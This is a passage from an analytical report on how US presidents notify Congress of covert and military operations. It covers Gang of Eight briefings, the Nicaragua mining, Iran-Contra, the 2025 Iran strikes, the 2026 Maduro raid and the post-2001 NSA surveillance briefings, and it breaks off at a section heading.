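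The drafters expected such disputes to be rare, but they meant the procedure to be used. Frank Church wanted the full Senate to decide important disagreements over secrecy. A committee vote could also prompt the party leaders or the president to settle the matter before it reached the floor. From January 2027, Democrats will have a one-seat majority on the committee, enough to start the process and refer a dispute to the Senate without a Republican vote.

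The House has a similar rule, summarised in the Congressional Research Service's *Procedures for Declassifying Intelligence of Public Interest* (2025). The House committee votes on release, and if the president objects within five days, it can take the matter to the full House. In January 2018 the committee's Republican majority used this rule to vote for releasing a memo that criticised the FBI's surveillance of a former Trump campaign adviser. President Donald Trump approved the release. On 24 March 2026 the committee voted to release transcripts of an inspector general's closed testimony about the complaint behind Trump's first impeachment. The transcripts appear in a strongly partisan statement from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, *DNI Tulsi Gabbard Exposes Conspiracy Used by Congress to Impeach President Trump* (2026). Both releases suited the president, so neither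 shows whether the House would overrule a president's objection.

#### Speaking on the floor

A member acting alone can also reveal a secret. The Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause provides that members "shall not be questioned in any other Place" for what they say in Congress. House precedents published by the Government Publishing Office treat floor speeches as obviously covered. Prosecutors therefore could not charge a member for describing a covert action on the floor. The clause would not give the same protection to a member who repeated the description in a television interview.

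The clause also leaves each chamber free to punish its own members. Both chambers' ethics committees can investigate disclosures of intelligence information, and the Senate's resolution lists censure, removal from the committee and expulsion as possible penalties. A member who acted this way would probably receive little secret information afterward.

No member is known to have used a floor speech to reveal the contents of a restricted briefing. The nearest precedent is from 1971, when Senator Mike Gravel read parts of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, into the record of a subcommittee. The Supreme Court held that the Speech or Debate Clause protected the reading but not his arrangements to have a private publisher print the papers. Someone had already leaked the papers to the press before Gravel read them, whereas a member of the Gang of Eight would have to decide,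 without legal advice or a second opinion, whether to expose an operation in which people might still be in danger.

### The case for restricted briefings

Supporters of restricted briefings argue that they reduce the risk of leaks. The two full committees have about forty members, plus cleared staff, so telling only eight people greatly reduces the number who could reveal a secret, deliberately or accidentally. In June 2025, after American forces bombed Iranian nuclear sites, someone leaked an early assessment suggesting that the damage was less than Trump had described. The administration then moved to limit what it shared with Congress. According to Axios' *Leaks are a problem* (2025), one administration source said that information leaked almost as soon as officials put it on the computer system they use to send intelligence to Congress.

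The evidence that Congress was responsible was thin. The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan trust over national security breaks down following Iran strikes* reported Speaker Mike Johnson's guess that the leak came "probably from this body". Himes called the leak unacceptable but objected to officials using "unsubstantiated speculation" to cut Congress off. Executive branch officials also had the assessment, and if one of them leaked it, briefing fewer members would not have prevented the leak. Still, a president usually cannot know in advance who will leak, and it is reasonable to limit the number of possible sources when exposure would be disastrous.

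The argument for secrecy is strongest when lives are at stake. If an operation depends on an agent inside a hostile government or a rescue team already on its way, a careless remark could kill someone, and few other members need the details immediately. The argument is much weaker for a programme that runs for years, because the committees have time to examine it and many people inside government learn about it.

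Supporters also point out that the eight are unusually powerful. They can take a concern straight to the president, as Hoekstra said he did, and they have more influence over legislation and money than an ordinary committee member. A president may listen more carefully to a Speaker than to a large committee. But even an influential leader who cannot consult a lawyer may not recognise that a programme has a legal problem.

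Perhaps the best argument for the Gang of Eight procedure is that presidents might otherwise tell Congress nothing, as happened before the Iran rescue attempt in 1980. Even critics of how presidents had used the procedure wanted to keep it. Rockefeller and Senator Olympia Snowe wrote in 2009 that many senators thought it served "an important purpose for quick and timely notifications" in extraordinarily sensitive cases.

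Keeping a secret to few people is a good reason to have a restricted channel, but it does not justify every restriction officials impose. A member could keep notes in a locked room without anyone else learning the secret. In 2009, Dennis Blair and Leon Panetta, both the government's own nominees for intelligence posts, acknowledged that restricted notice limited oversight. Blair told the Senate that such notice of two programmes begun after the attacks of 11 September 2001 had prevented the committees from carrying out their oversight, and Panetta also said that it restricted their ability to do so.

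### The fight of 2009 and 2010

In 2009 the House committee tried to stop the president from deciding who hears a briefing. Its version of that year's intelligence bill would have deleted the Gang of Eight provision and required the president to brief every member of both committees, unless a committee decided under its own written procedures that some members did not need access. The Federation of American Scientists (2009), which campaigns against excessive secrecy, reported that the committee accepted the need to protect intelligence but wrote that this had to be balanced against "the constitutional requirement for congressional oversight".

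The committee rejected a milder amendment that would have let the chairman and the senior minority member decide together whether to accept a president's request for a restricted briefing. This would have given the minority a real say, but the restriction would have applied unless both leaders opposed it.

Republicans on the committee objected that the bill ignored the president's constitutional powers over national security, provided no way to settle a dispute between the branches, and did not require committees to decide on a bipartisan basis. The last objection had some force, because a majority could have written the procedures alone.

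President Barack Obama's White House also opposed the bill, although his party controlled both chambers. On 8 July 2009 it announced that his senior advisers would recommend a veto if the provision stayed in. It cited a long tradition of cooperation between the branches. The Federation of American Scientists replied that the tradition dated only from 1980 and that Congress had already adjusted it in 1991.

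The Senate committee's more modest bill kept the Gang of Eight but required officials to tell all the other committee members when they were withholding information, and to describe the main features of the covert action. Blair, by then director of national intelligence, said he would recommend a veto of this version too. A few senators on the committee also opposed it, arguing that it would increase tension between the branches.

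The House eventually accepted the Senate's approach, and Obama signed the compromise in October 2010. The law left the president's power to restrict a briefing in place but added conditions such as the 180-day review. It did not include the House committee's proposal to let a member formally object through the director of national intelligence, who would have had to pass the objection to the president within 48 hours. That would have given a dissenting member a dated record without exposing the secret to anyone new.

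Congress could have relaxed its internal limits without either bill. The Federation of American Scientists' *New Light on Intelligence Notifications to Congress* said the ban on sharing seemed to be more a convention than a binding requirement, so the committees might achieve much of what the House wanted without a new law. The veto threat explains why Congress did not rewrite the statute, but it does not explain why the committees left their own rules unchanged.

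### Two modest changes

The first change would let members take notes and keep them in a committee safe. The Congressional Research Service listed note-taking as an option for Congress in 2010. Both chambers already have approved safes and secure rooms for Top Secret papers. A member could write during the briefing, date the pages and leave them with the committee's security staff.

Notes would help the member notice when an official's account changed from one briefing to the next, and would help settle later disputes about what officials had said. When leadership changes, as it will in January 2027, a new chairman could read what the previous one had heard, if the rules allowed it. But because notes can record only what officials chose to say, they would not help the member spot an omission or understand a difficult point of law, and the rest of the committee would know no more than before.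 A spy or a careless employee could also expose the notes, although the committees already store many other secrets.

The second change would let each of the eight bring one cleared staff member. An experienced lawyer or former intelligence officer could ask better questions, check an official's claims against earlier reports and help the member decide whether to object. Allowing staff would address Harman's complaint about counsel more directly than allowing notes would. It would also be a small change from existing practice, since staff directors have attended some Gang of Four briefings.

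Letting members bring an aide to these briefings would require some changes to the clearance rules. According to the Congressional Research Service, a House member's personal aides cannot hold the clearance needed for the most tightly restricted intelligence. The leaders of the House intelligence committee would therefore need to bring committee staff. The chairman decides which committee posts carry clearances, so the senior minority member would need a guarantee that the chairman could not block the minority's choice. The executive branch would also have to agree to give the aide access to the specific programme.

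Allowing each of the eight members one aide would double the number of people in Congress who knew the secret. A president could reasonably refuse this for a rescue mission due to start that night. For a programme expected to last years, the aides would add little to the risk already created by the officials and contractors who know about it. One aide still could not do the work of a committee staff, which can request documents and interview the people running a programme. If the aide found a serious problem, the member would still have the same options, from a private objection to a speech on the floor.

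## What happens when the president does not notify Congress?

When a president does not notify Congress, the operation usually goes ahead, and members find out later from officials or the press. The notification law sets no penalty for violations, and Congress has no veto over a covert action. Congress can withhold money, block nominees, issue subpoenas or sue, but these remedies are slow, and most need a majority in at least one chamber. Officials have also left members uninformed by mentioning an operation in only one obscure sentence, or by telephoning one party's leaders before the other's.

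### The mining of Nicaragua's harbours

In the early 1980s the CIA supported the Contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing Sandinista government. The intelligence committees knew about the programme and argued over its purpose. In December 1982 Congress passed the Boland Amendment, named after the House committee's chairman, Edward Boland, which barred the CIA from spending money to overthrow the Sandinistas. A year later Congress limited the programme to $24 million.

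In early 1984 the CIA mined Nicaragua's harbours. The dates below come mainly from the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report of the Select Committee on Intelligence* (1985).

| Date in 1984 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 31 January | The CIA briefs the House committee on the mining |
| 8 March | The Senate committee hears one sentence about it in a two-hour meeting |
| 13 March | The Senate committee hears much the same sentence again |
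| 5 April | The Senate approves another $21 million for the Contra programme |
| 9 April | Barry Goldwater, the Senate committee's chairman, writes to William Casey, the CIA's director |
| 10 April | Casey gives senators his first formal account, and the Senate votes 84 to 12 against funding the mining |
| 12 April | Casey tells CIA staff that the agency met all its legal duties to inform Congress |
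| 15 April | Daniel Patrick Moynihan, the Senate committee's vice chairman, says he will resign the post |
| 26 April | Casey apologises to the committee, and Moynihan stays |
| 6 June | Casey signs an agreement on future notice |
| October | Congress suspends money for the Contras' military operations |

On 8 March senators heard that magnetic mines "have been placed" in two harbours and at an oil terminal. The sentence left out who had placed them, so a listener could easily have assumed that the Contras had acted alone. Moynihan called the sentence "singularly obscure" and said the CIA had used American mines and an American ship under American command.

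The CIA replied that the mining had come up in 11 congressional briefings that year. Senator Jake Garn, a Republican on the committee, rejected his colleagues' conclusion that Casey had failed to notify them. *Playing Games*, an opinion piece in the student newspaper The Harvard Crimson, put some of the blame on Goldwater, who had agreed to postpone a committee meeting until 8 March. Senators probably could have learned more by asking. But the 1980 law required notice before a covert operation, and by 8 March the CIA had largely finished the mining.

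The concealment embarrassed the administration's own allies. In *Goldwater Writes CIA Director Scorching Letter*, Goldwater (1984) told Casey that he had been defending the extra money on the Senate floor when a committee member said the president had approved the mining. Goldwater strongly denied it, then found out the next day that it was true. "This is no way to run a railroad," he wrote. He called the mining an act of war and predicted that the House would defeat the request.

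In the June agreement, Casey promised the committee prior notice and adequate information about covert operations, including new operations within an existing programme. The committee had known about the president's finding on Nicaragua but not about this major step taken under it. Federal law now requires notice of any such "significant undertaking".

The Senate's vote against the mining was not binding, and Congress's decisions on funding had more effect. The proposal for the extra $21 million failed in July after House and Senate negotiators deadlocked. In October, Congress suspended funding until at least 28 February 1985, after which the programme could resume only if both chambers approved it. The Senate committee thought poor supervision of the programme had certainly contributed to the loss of funding. But the House had already voted in 1983 to end the programme, so the mining was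 not the only cause.

### The Iran arms sales

The government kept helping the Contras after the October cut-off. The congressional Iran-Contra committees' *Iran-Contra Affair* (1987) describes how Oliver North, of the White House's National Security Council staff, sent the Contras CIA intelligence through an intermediary in late 1984 and early 1985. Casey briefed the Senate committee about Nicaragua in April 1985, but Congress did not learn the extent of North's operation until late 1986.

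By then Reagan's administration was also selling arms to Iran. It hoped to free Americans held hostage in Lebanon and to improve relations with Iran. North used some of the profits from the sales to support the Contras.

| Date | What happened | What Congress knew |
|---|---|---|
| August to November 1985 | Israel sends American missiles to Iran, and the CIA helps with the November shipment | Nothing |
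| 17 January 1986 | Reagan signs a finding that authorises arms sales and tells Casey not to report it | Nothing |
| February to October 1986 | The United States supplies arms to Iran | Nothing |
| 3 November 1986 | A Lebanese magazine reveals the secret dealings | Members learn from the press |
| 17 December 1986 | The Justice Department defends the delay | Congress has begun inquiries |
| November 1987 | A joint congressional inquiry publishes its report | The committees conclude that officials broke the notice law |
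| 30 November 1990 | President George H. W. Bush refuses to sign a new oversight bill | Congress has to revise it |
| 14 August 1991 | Bush signs a revised version | The new notice rules become law |

The Associated Press' *Text of Reagan ‘Finding’ That OKd Arms Sale* (1987) reprints the finding, which the White House released in January 1987. Reagan cited the operation's "extreme sensitivity and security risks" and directed Casey to withhold the finding from Congress until told otherwise. Reagan could have used the Gang of Eight procedure but told none of the eight. Casey had signed his agreement with the Senate committee only 19 months before the finding. The secrecy lasted more than nine months after the finding and ended because of the magazine's report.

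#### The Justice Department's reading of "timely"

The 1980 law allowed a president to withhold prior notice but then required a report "in a timely fashion". The Justice Department's *The President’s Compliance with the “Timely Notification” Requirement of Section 501(b)* (1986) concluded that Reagan had complied.

The lawyers started from the Constitution, which gives the president "the executive Power". In their view, this includes full authority over foreign affairs, except where the Constitution sets limits or gives Congress a role. They relied on *United States v. Curtiss-Wright*, a 1936 case in which the Supreme Court called the president the "sole organ" of the federal government in international relations. They argued that any interpretation of a reporting law must leave this authority intact. They also pointed out that exposure halfway through an operation can do as much harm as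 exposure beforehand. They concluded that the president could wait to notify Congress until disclosure no longer threatened the operation's success.

On this reading, a president could withhold notice for as long as an operation remained secret and unfinished. The Iran sales dragged on partly because they were not achieving what Reagan wanted, so their failure would have let him withhold notice for longer. Lloyd Cutler, who had been Carter's White House counsel when Congress wrote the law, rejected the idea. According to *Congress Was Warned of Notification Law Leeway*, a press report from the time, he said the phrase gave a president "a little leeway, but certainly not 12 or 18 months".

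The lawyers acknowledged in a footnote that a delay of several months was open to dispute, and explained that they had worked under urgent time pressure without analysing every argument on both sides. They also noted that others considered the broad language in *Curtiss-Wright* unnecessary to the decision, and so not binding, because Congress had authorised the president's action in that case.

In 1987, the congressional Iran-Contra committees found that the failure to report the secret support for the Contras violated the notice law, and that the delay in notifying Congress about Iran "abused whatever flexibility Congress built into the statute".

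#### What followed

Prosecutors in the Iran-Contra affair did not charge any official with failing to notify Congress, because the notice law did not make that a crime. They instead charged officials over how they had answered Congress's questions. Robert McFarlane, Reagan's former national security adviser, pleaded guilty in 1988 to withholding information from Congress. President George H. W. Bush pardoned him and five others in 1992.

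Changing the law took almost five years. A sentence in the 1990 bill would have treated some requests to foreign governments or private citizens as covert actions. Congress wanted to stop presidents from avoiding the rules by asking someone else to act, as the Reagan administration had done with Israel. Bush objected because he feared the sentence would hamper ordinary diplomacy. The version he signed in 1991 kept the vague "timely" standard.

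### The strikes on Iran in June 2025

On 21 June 2025, American aircraft bombed three Iranian nuclear sites. Officials told the most senior Republicans before the strikes and most of the senior Democrats afterwards, according to *Trump administration briefed top Republicans before Iran strikes, but not some Democrats* (Ferris and Rimmer) and *Trump’s go-it-alone strategy on Iran risks dividing an already split Congress* (Arab News, 2025).

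| Date in June 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 21 June, before the strikes | Officials tell Speaker Mike Johnson, Senate Majority Leader John Thune and Tom Cotton, the Senate committee's chairman |
| 21 June, about 6 p.m. | Officials warn Senate Minority Leader Chuck Schumer of imminent military action, without naming the country |
| 21 June, after the strikes | Officials reach House Minority Leader Hakeem Jeffries. Mark Warner and Jim Himes, the senior Democrats on the intelligence committees, also learn of the strikes |
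| 23 June | Jeffries says that the Gang of Eight has still not had a briefing |
| 24 June | News organisations publish details of a leaked early damage assessment |
| 25 June | Reporters learn that the administration plans to share less classified information with Congress |

Schumer got a call just under an hour before the bombing. CNN first reported that he had heard afterwards, then corrected its story when the White House objected. Officials tried several times to reach Jeffries before the strikes. Himes said he learned of them from social media. Published accounts do not make clear when Rick Crawford, the Republican chairman of the House committee, found out.

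The White House described its contacts as "bipartisan courtesy calls". Johnson defended acting without Congress because "the imminent danger outweighed the time it would take for Congress to act". This is a reason not to wait for a vote, which could take days, but it does not explain why the White House could not telephone Warner and Himes before the bombing. A need for secrecy could justify telling fewer people, but not choosing them mainly by party. The White House official who spoke to CNN about the calls did not address the party breakdown.

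Jeffries said he had asked for a Gang of Eight briefing but had not received one by Monday 23 June, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hakeem Jeffries says ‘Gang of Eight’ has yet to be briefed*. The early damage assessment then leaked. Axios' *Trump to limit sharing classified info with Congress after leak* (2025) quoted an official who said the administration was "declaring a war on leakers".

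Johnson told Axios that Democrats had offered classified documents for others to view. But Good Morning America reported that the administration had not publicly named CAPNET, the system that carries classified material to Congress, as the source of the leak. In a 27 June letter to the attorney general and the FBI director, the House Intelligence Committee (2025) acknowledged no evidence of who was responsible.

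### The capture of Nicolás Maduro

Officials told nobody in the Gang of Eight before American forces struck targets across Venezuela on 3 January 2026 and captured its president, Nicolás Maduro, and his wife, Cilia Flores. The forces took the couple to New York to face drug and weapons charges.

| Date in January 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 3 January | The raid takes place, and officials start calling congressional leaders after it has begun |
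| 5 January | Officials brief the Gang of Eight and the leaders of the armed services and foreign affairs committees |
| 8 January | The Senate votes to take up a resolution ordering an end to unauthorised hostilities in Venezuela |

Semafor's *How Trump kept Republicans behind his Maduro campaign* reports that Schumer's spokesperson confirmed there was no advance notice. The complaint came from both parties, and The Daily Signal named Susan Collins of Maine as an early Republican critic.

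The administration gave three reasons for not notifying Congress before the Venezuela raid. Trump said that "Congress has a tendency to leak", according to Michigan Public's *Top Republicans praise Venezuela operation as some lawmakers question legal authority* (2026). Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the raid a "trigger-based mission", meaning that it could start only when several conditions were met on the same night. He said officials had watched for those conditions night after night and could not call members to say that something might happen in the next 15 days. Newsday (2026) also quotes him as calling the raid "largely a law-enforcement function".

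The uncertain date is the weakest of these reasons, because presidents report findings before covert actions begin, often before anyone can know the exact day. Senator Chris Coons later pointed out to Rubio that forces had rehearsed the raid for months. Rubio replied that the rehearsals were partly meant to determine whether the raid was feasible enough to offer the president, according to the Washington Examiner's *Rubio says Maduro capture was ‘trigger-based operation’*. That explains why Congress wasn't notified during the early rehearsals, but not why it wasn't notified during the final nights, when forces were ready and waiting.

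The fear of leaks deserves more weight, since a careless remark could have led Maduro to move or his guards to prepare an ambush. The same fear kept Carter silent about the hostage rescue in 1980. But Congress created the Gang of Eight channel in response to that episode, and the administration soon used it. Rubio briefed the eight earlier in the week that American and Israeli forces attacked Iran in February 2026. Just before the strikes, he tried to warn all of them and reached seven, according to Semafor's *Trump sidelines Republican Congress on Iran strikes*. The attack still went ahead. One success cannot prove that early notice is always safe, but it weakens the claim that such operations cannot allow it.

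### Intelligence reports stopped after both operations

Congress also lost some of its routine intelligence. *Exclusive-US intelligence sharing has fractured under Trump, officials say* (Banco and Landay, Reuters, 2026) reports, based on two unnamed sources, that members and their staff briefly stopped receiving reports from Director of National Intelligence Tulsi Gabbard's office in the days after the June 2025 strikes, and again after Maduro's capture. Gabbard's staff had blamed members of Congress for leaks to journalists.

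In 2025, Gabbard's office also stopped briefing Congress on threats to elections. She resigned in June 2026, and Jay Clayton, who became director in August, resumed the briefings. The reporters also found a lasting problem with the assessments that combine the agencies' views for officials and lawmakers. The CIA had stopped co-writing them, and the council that produces them had slowed down. Clayton's office said output remained close to "historic trendlines".

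The interruptions seem to have been short, but they came when members most needed to judge what the administration was telling them about a new conflict. They are also hard to reconcile with the duty to keep the committees "fully and currently informed". Officials may protect sensitive sources and methods, but the law does not let them stop an entire series of reports because they suspect a leak.

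### Why it matters whether an operation is military or covert

Democrats complained after both the Iran strikes and Maduro's capture that Trump had bypassed the Gang of Eight. This was probably not their strongest legal complaint, because the covert action rules cover only operations in which the government means to hide its role, and Trump announced both operations within hours. Scripps News' *Democrats slam Trump for not notifying Congress before Maduro raid* explains that notifying the Gang of Eight of operations like these is a custom that presidents have not always followed.

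The main law for an openly acknowledged attack is the War Powers Resolution of 1973, which has different notice rules and recipients.

| Type of operation | When the executive branch must tell Congress | Who hears |
|---|---|---|
| Covert action | In writing before it starts, with exceptions | The intelligence committees or the Gang of Eight |
| Intelligence gathering | On a continuing basis, including important planned activities | The intelligence committees |
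| Military operation involving hostilities | Consultation beforehand "in every possible instance", and a written report within 48 hours | The Speaker and the Senate's president pro tempore, then the foreign affairs committees |
| Arrest by law enforcement | No general duty to give notice of a particular arrest | The judiciary committees oversee the Justice Department |

The War Powers Resolution does not require the president to send the report due within 48 hours to the minority leaders or to anyone on the intelligence committees. Calling an operation military can therefore leave out the members and staff who know most about the intelligence behind it. However, the resolution requires the president to end unauthorised hostilities within 60 days, with up to 30 more to withdraw safely, while covert actions have no such deadline.

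By describing the Maduro raid as law enforcement, the administration could also argue that the military part needed no vote in Congress. Senator Mike Lee, a Republican, questioned the raid's constitutional basis on the morning it happened. Rubio then told him that the military had acted to protect the people carrying out an arrest warrant, and Lee concluded that the president probably had the authority. Rubio later called the operation "a law enforcement function to capture an indicted drug trafficker", according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Reacts to Maduro’s Arrest With an Eye on the Midterms*.

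But one operation can fall under several sets of rules at once. In September 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said that the agency's cyber operations had produced the "flawless intelligence picture" that let special forces find Maduro within four minutes of landing (Matishak, 2026, *CIA official touts agency’s Cyber Mission Center in capture of Venezuela’s Maduro*). Calling the raid an arrest did not change the CIA's separate duty to inform the intelligence committees about its own part in it. If the agency also took secret steps to influence events in Venezuela, those would have needed a finding.

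The War Powers Resolution has also proved hard to enforce. In November 2025 the Senate voted 51 to 49 against taking up a resolution to stop unauthorised strikes on Venezuela. After the raid it voted to take up a similar one, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Capture of Venezuela’s Nicolás Maduro* (2026). Some Republicans who had supported taking it up withdrew their support after Rubio promised not to put troops on the ground, according to Straight Arrow's *Rubio explains why Congress wasn’t told about Maduro capture operation*. Even if both chambers pass such a resolution, the president can veto it. When the 2026 war with Iran reached the 60-day limit, Trump claimed the limit did not apply because hostilities had ended, as PBS's *Trump says deadline for Congress to approve Iran war doesn't apply* reports.

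### What Congress can do in response

With no veto over a covert action, Congress has to rely on indirect powers.

#### Withholding money

A president can usually start a covert action without asking Congress for new funds. The CIA has a contingency reserve, which Congress funds each year for unforeseen needs. The agency can pay for a new operation from this reserve without further approval, as the Congressional Research Service explains. But it normally has to ask Congress to refill the reserve every year, and the committees can then refuse or attach conditions.

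Congress's power to withhold money works best when the intelligence committees already know about a programme. In May 1983 the Senate Intelligence Committee told the Reagan administration that it would approve no more money for the covert programme in Nicaragua until the president explained the programme's aims in a new finding. CIA director William Casey brought a draft in August, members told him it was too broad, and the administration revised it before Reagan signed it.

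In 1984 the Senate tried to use funding to enforce the notification law. Its version of the $21 million request put $14 million in the contingency reserve and let the CIA use that money only if it obeyed the law. The condition was dropped with the rest of the request in July. The design was sensible because the CIA would have lost access to the money if it had not notified Congress. Congress returned to the idea in its 2022 rule on controlled access programmes.

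A funding ban comes too late for an operation that lasts only a few days, and members cannot use one against an operation they have never heard of. Officials may also find money elsewhere. After the 1984 cut-off, Reagan's aides supported the Contras with donations from foreign governments and profits from arms sales to Iran. A president can veto a bill that contains a ban, though this is risky if the bill also funds the rest of the government.

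#### Blocking nominees

The Senate must confirm the directors of national intelligence and the CIA, so senators can refuse to vote on a nominee until they receive documents, or ask nominees to promise to notify Congress promptly. The choice of official can affect what Congress is told, as Clayton's decision to resume the election briefings suggests.

The Senate has this leverage only when a post is vacant, and the House never has it. A president can also leave an acting official in charge for months. In June 2026 Trump stalled his own nominee for director of national intelligence, disrupting the Senate's effort to renew an important surveillance programme, according to the Associated Press' *Trump delays his own national intelligence nominee, fueling tension with fellow Republicans* (2026). Senators gain little by delaying a nominee the president is in no hurry to install, and a long vacancy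 can weaken the agency they are trying to oversee.

#### Subpoenas and contempt

Democrats will be able to use subpoenas in the inquiries they plan for 2027. But investigators need some idea of what to ask for, so a subpoena is more useful after a leak than when an activity is still secret.

If an official refuses to comply, the chamber can vote to hold that person in contempt of Congress, a crime that can carry up to a year in jail. But the chamber sends the case to a federal prosecutor who works for the president's Justice Department. The department has long maintained that it need not prosecute officials who withhold material because the president has claimed executive privilege, a right to keep certain communications confidential. The threat of prosecution is therefore much weaker against a serving official who follows the president's orders than against a private citizen.

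Each chamber also has its own power to arrest people who defy it, but neither has used this power since the 1930s. Sending officers to detain a CIA director would risk a confrontation with armed federal agents, so the threat of arrest is not very credible.

#### Lawsuits

Courts seldom decide whether a president has told Congress enough. Anyone who sues in federal court must have standing, meaning a specific injury that the court can remedy. In *Raines v. Byrd* (1997), the Supreme Court held that six members of Congress lacked standing to challenge a law that they said weakened Congress as a whole. A single senator who sued over a missing briefing would probably face the same objection.

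Judges also avoid disputes they think the elected branches should settle between themselves. Before the Nicaragua affair, Goldwater sued Carter for ending a defence treaty with Taiwan without the Senate's consent. In 1979 the Supreme Court ordered a lower court to dismiss the case. Four justices considered it a political question, unsuitable for any court.

Secrecy also makes it difficult for courts to review these decisions. In its 1986 opinion, the Justice Department cited a 1948 Supreme Court case in which the justices said it would be "intolerable" for courts to overturn decisions based on secrets without having the relevant information. Judges could partly overcome this problem by reading classified documents in private, but they usually defer to officials who warn that a case would harm national security.

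A whole chamber, or a committee acting with its authority, has a better chance in court than one member. In 2020 a federal appeals court held that a House committee had standing to enforce a subpoena against Donald McGahn, Trump's former White House counsel. But the committee issued the subpoena in April 2019, and McGahn did not testify until June 2021, under a settlement and after Trump had left office. A dispute over a covert action would probably take at least as long, because the two sides would first have to argue about which secrets the judge could see.

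## What were congressional leaders told about NSA surveillance after 2001?

From October 2001, officials told a few congressional leaders that the NSA was intercepting some Americans' international calls and emails without court orders. The briefings were oral, the leaders had no lawyer to advise them, and some later disagreed with the White House about whether they had approved. Both intelligence committees knew about a second programme, the bulk collection of phone records, but the House committee did not pass on an official explanation of it to other members before a vote in 2011. In 2013 the director of national intelligence publicly gave a false answer about the phone records programme.

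### Who knew about the programme

On 4 October 2001, President George W. Bush authorised the NSA to collect communications inside the United States without a court order. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) ordinarily required one from a special court that sits in secret. *Review of Senator John D. Rockefeller's Service* (Adler, Ekberg and colleagues, 2014), written by the senator's aides, describes the programme's two parts. The NSA intercepted the content of calls and emails into or out of the country when it believed that someone in al-Qaeda or an allied group was taking part. It also collected metadata in bulk, which are records of who contacted whom, when and for how long.

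Congress later ordered a review by the inspectors general, or internal watchdogs, of five agencies. Their *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2009) lists about 49 briefings for members and staff up to January 2007. Only 17 took place before the *New York Times* revealed the programme in December 2005. The administration's list shows about 15 briefings before that date, according to USA Today's *Congress told 30 times about NSA programs* (2006).

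| Date | What happened | Members told so far |
|---|---|---|
| 4 October 2001 | Bush signs the first authorisation | None |
| 25 October 2001 | Officials brief Porter Goss and Nancy Pelosi of the House committee, and Bob Graham and Richard Shelby of the Senate committee | 4 |
| 4 December 2001 | Officials brief Daniel Inouye and Ted Stevens, who lead the Senate's defence appropriations subcommittee | 6 |
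| 29 January 2003 | Officials brief three new committee leaders, Jane Harman, Pat Roberts and Jay Rockefeller | 9 |
| 10 and 12 March 2004 | Officials brief the whole Gang of Eight, then the House majority leader | 13 |
| 23 September 2004 | Officials brief the House committee's new chairman, Peter Hoekstra | 14 |
| 17 May 2006 | Officials brief both full committees for the first time | Every committee member |

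The totals come from matching the offices listed in a declassified NSA Office of the Inspector General timeline with the people who held them. The timeline includes only documented briefings and has gaps, so the true number before December 2005 may be slightly higher than 14. By May 2006, 31 members had attended at least one briefing, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *First congressional briefings on NSA surveillance given*.

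Far more people knew about the surveillance in the executive branch than in Congress. According to the NSA Office of the Inspector General's *NSA IG Report*, a 2009 draft that former NSA contractor Edward Snowden leaked, more than 190 people had access within 30 days and more than 500 by June 2002, when only six members of Congress knew. This fell well short of the standard lawmakers set in 1991 for covert actions, which called for an equally small circle of officials.

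NSA director Michael Hayden wanted to keep Congress informed but needed White House approval for each member he briefed. In October 2002 he testified publicly to a joint inquiry by two congressional committees into the attacks of 11 September 2001. He asked the members to find out from their constituents where the line between security and liberty should be. Adler and colleagues point out that 31 of the committees' 35 members did not know the NSA had already moved that line a year earlier.

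Hayden later insisted that he had told the leaders how big the programme was. "They've got to know this is bigger than a bread box," he recalled in HuffPost's *Bush's Secret Spy Programs*. He also told the inspectors general that nobody in Congress ever suggested stopping it. But Harman said she had asked Alberto Gonzales, Bush's White House counsel and then attorney general, whether the government was running any other undisclosed programmes, and he "looked me in the eye and said 'no'". Both accounts could be right, since a member can understand the scale of one activity without hearing about another.

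### Was the limited notice legal?

In her letter to Bush of 4 January 2006, Harman argued that the programme was not a covert action and so did not qualify for restricted notice. Two weeks later, a Congressional Research Service analysis, *Statutory Procedures Under Which Congress Is To Be Informed* (Cumming, 2006), concluded that if the programme was intelligence collection, notifying only the Gang of Eight "would appear to be inconsistent with the law". Most of the early briefings went to an even smaller group, the Gang of Four, which has no basis in statute.

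Bush responded publicly that officials had briefed congressional leaders more than a dozen times and that those leaders could have objected. Cumming expected officials to argue legally that they had a duty to protect sensitive sources and methods, and that even a general discussion might reveal how the NSA worked. They could also say that committee leaders had accepted limited briefings for years.

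The first argument is a good reason to withhold technical details, because an al-Qaeda member who knew which cables the NSA was watching would have avoided them. But the 1980 allowance for withholding sensitive details did not explicitly extend to concealing a programme's existence from the committees.

The second argument is that the committees were partly responsible. Their own rules gave every member access to all papers and other material the committee received. Because officials briefed the leaders orally, there were no papers for the other members to request.

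The administration could instead have asked Congress to amend FISA. In answers published by the Department of Justice, Gonzales said that members of Congress had advised that this would be "difficult, if not impossible" without exposing the programme. That advice could only have come from the very few members who already knew about it.

### Rockefeller's letter

Rockefeller became the Senate committee's vice chairman in January 2003. After his second briefing, on 17 July, he wrote a letter by hand to Vice President Dick Cheney. James Risen, one of the reporters who broke the story, later wrote that officials had told Rockefeller he must write the letter himself.

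Rockefeller told Cheney that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney". He could not consult staff or counsel on his own, so he felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse" the activities. The briefing reminded him of Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon project to search large stores of personal data for signs of terrorism, which made him more worried about the administration's direction.

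Rockefeller kept a copy of his letter to Cheney in a sealed envelope "to ensure that I have a record of this communication", according to NBC News' *A glimpse inside the supersecret world of intel*. Cheney never replied. Rockefeller published the letter in December 2005, after Hayden confirmed that it contained nothing classified.

Roberts, the committee's Republican chairman, criticized Rockefeller's letter, saying that senators have "significant tools" for influencing the executive branch and that "feigning helplessness is not one of those tools", The Washington Times (2005) reported. Cheney later called it "a bit of a CYA letter", meaning one written to protect its author, and said nobody had objected in the crucial meetings, according to The Hill's *Cheney Calls Rockefeller Wiretap Objection A ‘CYA’*.

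Roberts had a point, since Rockefeller could have asked to read the Justice Department's legal opinion or kept pressing for another briefing. He could also have told his committee, although the leaders said that officials had forbidden this. But to use those tools well he needed to know what was wrong, and with no lawyer to help him he had little chance of finding out. Even people much closer to the programme did not know. A single Justice Department lawyer, John Yoo, had written the opinions supporting it, and his own superior was unaware of them. When the NSA's general counsel asked to see the original opinion, Cheney's counsel refused and read a few paragraphs over the telephone instead.

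### The meeting of 10 March 2004

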